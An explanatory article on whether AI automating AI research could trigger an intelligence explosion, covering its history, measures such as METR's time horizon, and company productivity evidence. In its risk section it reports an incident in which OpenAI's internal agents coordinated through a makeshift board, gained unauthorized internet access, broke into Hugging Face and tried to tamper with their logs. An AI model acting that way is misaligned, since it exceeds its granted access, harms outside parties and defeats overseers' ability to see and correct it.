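# AI that speeds up AI research: could the feedback loop cause a sharp jump in capabilities?

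## How AI could speed up its own development

People build artificial intelligence mostly by writing software, running experiments on computers and studying the results. AI systems have become good at much of that work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies with the most capable models, now use those models to write code, find bugs and test research ideas for their successors. If each new model is better at this work than the last, it can help more in developing the next one, creating a feedback loop.

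This kind of feedback also occurs in other technologies. For example, better computer chips run the tools that engineers use to design the next generation of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI differs in how much of the work it takes over. A design tool speeds up some of an engineer's tasks, whereas AI models take over one task after another, so each improvement in the models speeds up a larger share of the process.

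The question is whether this could cause a sharp jump, meaning several years of AI progress, at the recent pace, within a year or less. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. More and better research labour yields better AI.
3. Each round adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Nothing else the work needs, such as computing power, data or calendar time, blocks it.

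Companies and evaluators can directly test whether AI can do research work. Companies can count the code that models write. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026. Evaluators can give AI systems research tasks that skilled people have already been timed on. Code is the easiest part of research to count, but researchers also have to choose which problems deserve the effort, and Anthropic concedes that its models still fall well short of people in choosing goals.

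Chan and colleagues illustrate the value of research labour with a thought experiment in which AI companies have a tenth as many researchers and progress probably slows dramatically. Measured productivity is better evidence, but it needs careful interpretation because speeding up one task does not speed up the whole project equally. If coding takes half of a team's time and models make it instantaneous, the team works at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit, set by the parts that have not sped up, Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when human code review became the new bottleneck.

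New ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining a constant rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. For AI, economists use past data to estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency (roughly, how much a given amount of computing can achieve) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, where AI can replace every human researcher at a company without slowing the work, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

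How much automated researchers could speed up AI development depends largely on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) frames this as a question of whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, adding many automated researchers speeds up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics hold that they are complements, because somebody must eventually test the ideas in large experiments, so the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Company records of spending on staff and chips provide evidence on this question, and the supply of training data and the length of training runs also matter.

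### From data to a working model

AI can help with every stage of building a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its day.

To build a model, developers first collect text, code, images and other data, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide how much of each kind to include. Increasingly, they also have existing models write new material, called synthetic data. Researchers choose between mixtures by training small models on each and comparing the results.

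The next step is pre-training, in which software feeds the material to a large neural network and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that it predicts the next piece of text with less error. Researchers do much of their work before the run begins. They test changes to the network's design, or to the rule that adjusts the weights, on small models and extrapolate to full size, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea. Engineers then spread the calculation over many chips and keep it from crashing. A run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

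A model that has only been pre-trained can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish long tasks. Companies add those abilities in post-training, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt (for example, by testing the code it wrote), and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Researchers write the problems, build the simulated workplaces where models practise, and try to make checkers that a model cannot fool. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that post-training has recently come to need a great deal of computing.

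Staff then test the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), check it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and decide whether to release it or train it further. In deployment, the company runs many copies of the model, and engineers work to cut the cost of each answer and connect the model to search engines and other tools. The company first uses the models that matter most for the loop internally, so even before its public release, a model can start helping to develop its successor.

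AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute goes into the final training runs. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, which includes training many small models that companies never release. Inference compute runs finished models. All three draw on the same limited supply of chips. An automated researcher uses inference compute to work on an idea and experiment compute to test it, so if a company used all its chips to run more automated researchers, they would have none left for experiments.

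### Why the software loop is the faster one

Hardware advances give a company more or better chips, while software advances use better data, training methods and code to get more out of the chips it already has.

Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

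Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm counts the same as more chips. Genewein and colleagues split its recent growth into three factors: compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency rises threefold. Together these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up, software supplies about 45 per cent of that growth, or nearly 58 per cent using the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress that they also cite. A freeze on new chips would therefore leave roughly half of the growth if software progress continued at the same pace. It might not, because algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Nobody has observed a frontier company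 working for years on a fixed stock of chips.

Economists measure how strongly one part of the loop drives another using elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so a low one at any step weakens the whole loop, even if the others are high. Suppose that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a one per cent gain in capability raises the rate of new algorithmic improvements by 0.8 per cent. A one per cent gain in efficiency then raises the rate of new improvements by 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented; the real ones are hard to get because they depend on data that AI companies mostly keep to themselves.

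The software loop is faster than the hardware loop because copying a program takes almost no time. If a team finds a way to run the same model on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers as soon as the new code passes its tests. If an AI system designs a better chip, people still have to manufacture it, build a data center for it and find the electricity, which takes years. Some software gains are also slow, since a better pre-training method helps only when the next run ends, months later, but in the meantime a company can keep improving its existing model through post-training. Because software can improve faster than hardware, much of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, a sharp jump in capabilities from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

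### Good's argument and its gap

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long, and imagined them sharpening their wits by talking to one another. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of machines that design machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but did not try to guess what principles they would use.

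Good's argument has a gap at the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, progress may not accelerate, or even continue for long. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next improvement is 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop. In effect, Good argued for the first two of the four premises and assumed the other two.

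Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since around 2000, gave the process its current name, recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he framed it around a "seed AI" whose improvements increase its capacity to improve itself, not just its skill at some task. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that his definition of an intelligence explosion requires that investing thought in better thinking raise the returns on further such investment.

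Yudkowsky thought this condition would probably hold. In 2008 he argued that progress was already roughly exponential with human brains that stayed the same, so it should become faster than exponential if the products of that progress began to do the research. He thought a middle course was unlikely. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as writing that such a process should either peter out rapidly "or else go FOOM", his word for a sudden, runaway gain. He also expected this to happen inside a single system, because AI projects of the day had such different designs that one could hardly use another's improvements, so whichever project pulled ahead would keep its gains.

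The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, in an exchange that began on a blog in 2008 and went on for years. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he lists fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team and its AI could overtake the world. He argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of work, and that brains resemble cities and economies, in which a large amount of good detail matters more than the overall plan. The research group AI Impacts summarizes his view as being that the key to intelligence is having many tools, most of them quite specific. On this view, no single insight is valuable enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

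The evidence so far has favoured Hanson's view of how AI improves over Yudkowsky's. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and Anthropic describes the work in between as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up. The teams are also large, and the companies are spending a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. The shared transformer design has removed much of Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that one developer's improvements could not work in another's systems, although companies may still keep their improvements secret.

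Even if AI progress depends on many small improvements, it could still accelerate, because AI systems can supply trial and error in great quantity. Chan and colleagues calculate that if models reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where companies now employ thousands. The need for many small improvements would hold back a workforce of that size much less than a lone genius. Another of Hanson's objections, that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, has held up better. If it is correct, the millions of AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments.

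### Four things under one name

Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), deliberately applies it whether successive systems' abilities grow explosively, progress merely speeds up by some multiple, or the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they used separate terms in their analysis.

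The weakest version of the claim is that AI contributes to AI development, whether or not it speeds that work up. This is plainly true, and was true before language models could write code, because researchers had long used programs to search for network designs and tune the settings of training runs.

Full automation means that AI can do all the work of AI research, whether or not a company uses it that way. A company might keep its human researchers because regulators require it or because habits change slowly. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which is the clearest definition. Even if a company had such a system, the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than its automated workforce.

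Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster even if compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. It could begin before AI research is fully automated, if AI's partial help with research were strong enough, and it might not begin even after full automation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, cautions that gains over a limited number of generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

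In its most extreme sense, an "intelligence explosion" means that capability becomes infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only in this sense, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances happening in months or less, so the two groups could disagree about whether an explosion is possible and still expect the same events. Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with the interval continuing to halve. The intervals add up to twenty-four months, when capability would in theory be infinite. Now suppose the intervals shrink from twelve months towards a minimum of three, perhaps because training runs take that long. Progress speeds up with every doubling but never becomes infinite. Near that minimum, four doublings that would once have taken four years take a little over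 twelve months, which is already a sharp jump.

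## What counts as a sharp jump, and why speed matters

When people say that AI progress has jumped, they may mean that models have reached a high level of capability, that they are improving fast, that the improvement is speeding up, or that a single model is far above the trend. If the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, that describes its level of capability. If that figure doubles every four months, progress is fast, but it is accelerating only if the doubling time shrinks. If a new model can complete 100-hour tasks when the trend pointed to 12-hour tasks, that is a discontinuity, and progress may return to its old pace afterwards.

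The claim that AI will soon automate AI research is easy to confuse with the claim that progress will then keep accelerating even without more compute. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought treated these as separate conclusions. The evidence made him much more confident in the first, but only moderately more confident in the second.

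### Rival yardsticks

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if output goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year without that four-year step. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now. Output matters to everybody and quirks in a benchmark can't inflate it, but it responds late. It might hardly change if a company used much better models only internally, or if slow construction and regulation held back their use. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might accelerate only in "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing AI code, while broader, economically valuable abilities improve more slowly.

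AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. It searched the history of technology for jumps of ten years or more and found some that were far larger. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram. Ten years is a demanding standard for AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a single model would have to complete tasks more than 100,000 times as long as the trend predicts. An acceleration spread over many releases might never meet that standard, however steep it became.

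A third option is to set a threshold on effective compute, such as a tripling of its growth rate. Genewein and colleagues put recent growth at about 11-fold a year, so tripling the rate would mean fitting three years of growth into one, or about 1,400-fold. Software would have to improve more than five times as fast as today if the supply of chips kept growing as it does now, and between six and seven times as fast if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The weakness of this threshold is that effective compute measures the inputs to a model, and the same multiple may improve ability more at one scale than at another.

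Chan and colleagues count years of progress compressed into months as a sharp jump, but acknowledge that future work still needs to make this criterion precise.

The same events can count as a sharp jump by one yardstick and not by another. Suppose a company made three years of progress in six months, spread over several internal models, while the economy carried on as before. That would meet Chan and colleagues' description, and effective compute would probably have passed its threshold too. But AI Impacts would find no ten-year discontinuity, and Christiano's test would not yet have a result. Compression is the most useful yardstick for studying the loop because it can show a change before the wider economy does. But it needs a scale for measuring progress, and researchers mostly use the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

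### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each length.

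The figure describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The figure is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

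Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a table drawn from METR's data in October 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) at about 4.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours. Newer models have overtaken both.

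METR has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. A model that solves most of the hardest tasks leaves little evidence about where its limit lies, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

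Small choices in the analysis also matter more as the hard tasks run out. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days with the newer set, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

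Even with perfect measurements, equal multiples of the horizon might not be equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. This may explain part of the speed-up that METR measured.

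The doubling time is nonetheless more robust than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if the people who attempted METR's harder tasks were more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

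A larger uncertainty is how far success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its contractors knew as little about the surrounding project as a new hire would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the measured ones.

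*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. METR added much longer tasks and others that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

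### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks go from every model failing to every model passing within a year or two, so no single test covers enough years to show a change in the pace of progress. The research organization Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its first application, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

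They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise above that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

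On the paper's original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of about 23 per cent for GPT-4 and about 88 per cent for GPT-5. The published index stretches the scale to make the numbers easier to read, which does not affect comparisons of pace.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that a fixed gain in units corresponds roughly to a fixed multiple of the time horizon, so steady gains on the ECI mean exponential growth in the time horizon. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Anyone who reports an acceleration therefore has to name the scale, because steady doubling curves sharply upward on a chart marked in hours.

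The index shares the faults of the tests behind it, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Its single number doesn't show that some companies' models are better at code and others' at images. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice. Newer benchmarks also tend to look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them. The scores leave out speed and price.

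In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A high ECI score shows that a model ranks above other models, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the model could replace a person.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal an acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. On average, it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations where the pace had not changed. Applied to real models, it found a break in April 2024, after which yearly progress rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units. With so many false alarms, this would be weak evidence on its own, but the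 time horizon also began growing faster at about the same time.

### From seven months to twelve days

If the time horizon's doubling time falls from seven months to four, as in 2024, progress is 7/4 = 1.75 times as fast, and a year brings what used to take 21 months. That is well short of a sharp jump. To fit three years of progress at the four-month pace into one year, the horizon would have to double about every 40 days.

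If progress sped up tenfold from the four-month pace, the horizon would double about every twelve days. The three doublings that now take a year would take about five weeks. In that time, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

With so few data points, release dates can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose the time horizon of a company's internal models doubles every four months. The company releases a model with a 12-hour time horizon in January, then nothing until September, when it releases one with a 48-hour horizon. The public record shows no progress for eight months, then a fourfold increase in a day. If the company releases another model two weeks later because a separate project has finished, the chart looks even steeper.

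Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 illustrate the problem. They came out about two and a half months apart, and the horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, which is nine months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time. Taken at face value, progress was 3.6 times as fast as before. But the two models' confidence intervals overlap, and the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time rose only from about 49 to 70 minutes, which implies a pace about 1.4 times the old one. Whether the change looks like a sharp jump or a modest acceleration therefore depends on the success rate used to measure it.

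A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison of two, and more reliable still if each model is dated to when its developer first had it working. Outsiders rarely know that date. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. He argues that the internal models rule out that interpretation and show a faster trend.

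### Why the rate matters for catastrophic risk

How much harm an AI system could do depends mostly on its level of capability. The speed of progress determines how long people have at each level to find out what the system does, correct it and prepare for the next level. Safeguards take time to put in place, and some of that time is hard to shorten.

| Safeguard | Calendar time | AI progress in that time at a tenfold pace, measured at today's pace |
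|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon evaluation of one model | at least 1–2 weeks | at least 10–20 weeks |
| A new large training run, if a fault requires one | about 3 months | 2.5 years |
| The Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, from the published genome to its first authorization | about 11 months | 9 years |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | about 39 months | 32 years |

Nobody knows whether a tenfold pace could last for three years, so the last row only indicates scale. The first row is more worrying, because even a brief acceleration could make a test result obsolete. If the time horizon doubled every twelve days, a company could have a model twice as capable on that measure before METR had finished testing the previous one. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, an eightfold acceleration also took two to three months to detect. By then, AI would have made as much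 progress as in 16 to 24 months at the old pace.

Speed would also bring benefits forward, including medical cures, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They see three main dangers.

One risk of a sharp jump is that defences fall behind. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person after another. A model that can help make a biological weapon might also arrive before the safeguards against its misuse.

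Sceptics reply that attackers face physical delays too, because new technologies need experiments, special materials and supply chains, and more intelligence cannot remove all of those delays. Models may also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society some warning. In computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital, defenders could keep pace if organizations installed fixes quickly enough. The sceptics' reply is weakest in biology, because a single successful design can do great harm without a factory, while defenders need factories to counter it. Uneven progress does not help there either if models gain the dangerous ability early.

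People could also lose oversight of the research. As AI systems take over more of it, fewer people see the work closely enough to notice faults, and human expertise fades. A system with goals its developers did not intend could then pass those goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Faster progress would leave less time to investigate such an incident before more capable agents were at work.

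AI could speed up safety research too, but perhaps less than it speeds up work on capabilities. AI systems working on their own have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. However, automated research works best where a computer can score the result, and much of safety research consists of deciding what to test and whether to believe the answer. The evaluations that METR's staff rejected were an attempt at this kind of work. If models learn to make AI more capable before they learn to judge whether it is safe, a general acceleration will widen the gap between capabilities and safety research. Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems could narrow it, though Chan and colleagues regard doing so reliably as an unsolved problem.

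The last danger they describe is that one actor gains a decisive lead. Checks on power, between states or between branches of a government, work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A small lead in AI could give a state a large advantage in cyberwarfare. Leaders who had automated important state functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

So far, though, rivals have usually caught up within months. In the 2025 data of Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or some four months of progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models also trail the best closed ones by four months. Such a lag matters little at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the current rate. Whether the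 leader could keep that advantage depends on how quickly its methods leak or rivals rediscover them, and on whether the rivals' own research is accelerating too. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could push other states to threaten or take preemptive action.

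## What AI coding agents add to AI development

Coding is the part of AI research that AI systems have taken over most. They do it as coding agents, in which a language model works in a loop with ordinary software tools. The model writes a command to open a file or run a test, for example. The software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next command. An agent can continue like this for hours without a person typing anything.

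### From request to merge

Suppose a researcher wants training runs to lose less work when a chip fails. The training software saves the model's weights once an hour, so each failure can waste up to an hour of work on thousands of chips. The researcher asks an agent to make the software save every ten minutes without slowing the run by more than one per cent. So far, the researcher has chosen the problem and set the limit on slowdown.

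The agent finds the code that saves the weights, reads it and its tests, and rewrites it to save them in the background while training continues. It runs the tests, reads the error messages and corrects its mistakes. Then it starts a small training job on a few chips, stops it halfway and checks that it resumes properly.

Everything passes, but the researcher notices that the new code keeps a second copy of the weights in memory. There is room for that with a small test model but not with a full-size one. The researcher points this out, and the agent changes the code to save the weights in pieces. The correction takes a minute, but without it the first full-size run might have crashed.

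The agent now submits a pull request, a proposal that shows every line it has added or removed. At Anthropic, a separate copy of Claude checks each proposal for bugs and security flaws. Human engineers review code too. Once they approve the change, it is merged into the shared codebase. Someone still has to decide whether the next large run should use it.

Agents can also do much of the work of diagnosing failures. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

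### What the companies report

In May 2026, Anthropic could attribute more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its production codebase to Claude. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The May 2026 figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other software generated. But the share of code Claude wrote is weak evidence of how much time it saved.

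Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of the increase came after the end of 2025, when the figure was 2.5 times the 2024 level. It had reached 5.8 times by early 2026 (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

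In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents work. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. An hour that an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as an hour that solves the problem, so the ratio does not mean that agents did three times as much work as people. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

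OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear. Anthropic reports a 76 per cent success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also used an AI judge, but counted a session as a success only if it needed no correction, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

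### Trials, surveys and rejected code

The best-known evidence against large gains is a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

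The developers in METR's first trial used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, so the trial is weak evidence about current agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks and the new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

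METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

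*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who seemed to gain most had a speed-up of 25 per cent. These effects are still modest, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

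Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by comparing AI models with each other. METR piloted this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly giving participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that trains an existing model further. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a task with a clear numerical goal. The pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

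Workers report larger gains in surveys than the trials measured. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the value and speed of their work. Depending on the question's wording, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it. The median reported speedup was threefold. Respondents estimated that AI had let them produce 1.3 times as much value a year earlier, and they expected that figure to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

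METR has also checked whether code that passes tests is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then runs tests on its fix. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved 68 per cent. After allowing for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

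Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and code quality has probably improved since. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Even so, the study is a reason to doubt that lines of code or benchmark scores translate directly into finished work.

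### Why self-reports run high

People misjudge how long work would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of how AI affected the time they took were off by about 40 percentage points. Inexperience with the tools may explain part of this error, and people who use agents every day might judge better. But they also have less and less recent experience of working without AI to compare against.

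AI also changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the person can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the website may be worth too little to have been built by hand. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking its staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, but that wording cannot correct for staff misjudging how long work takes.

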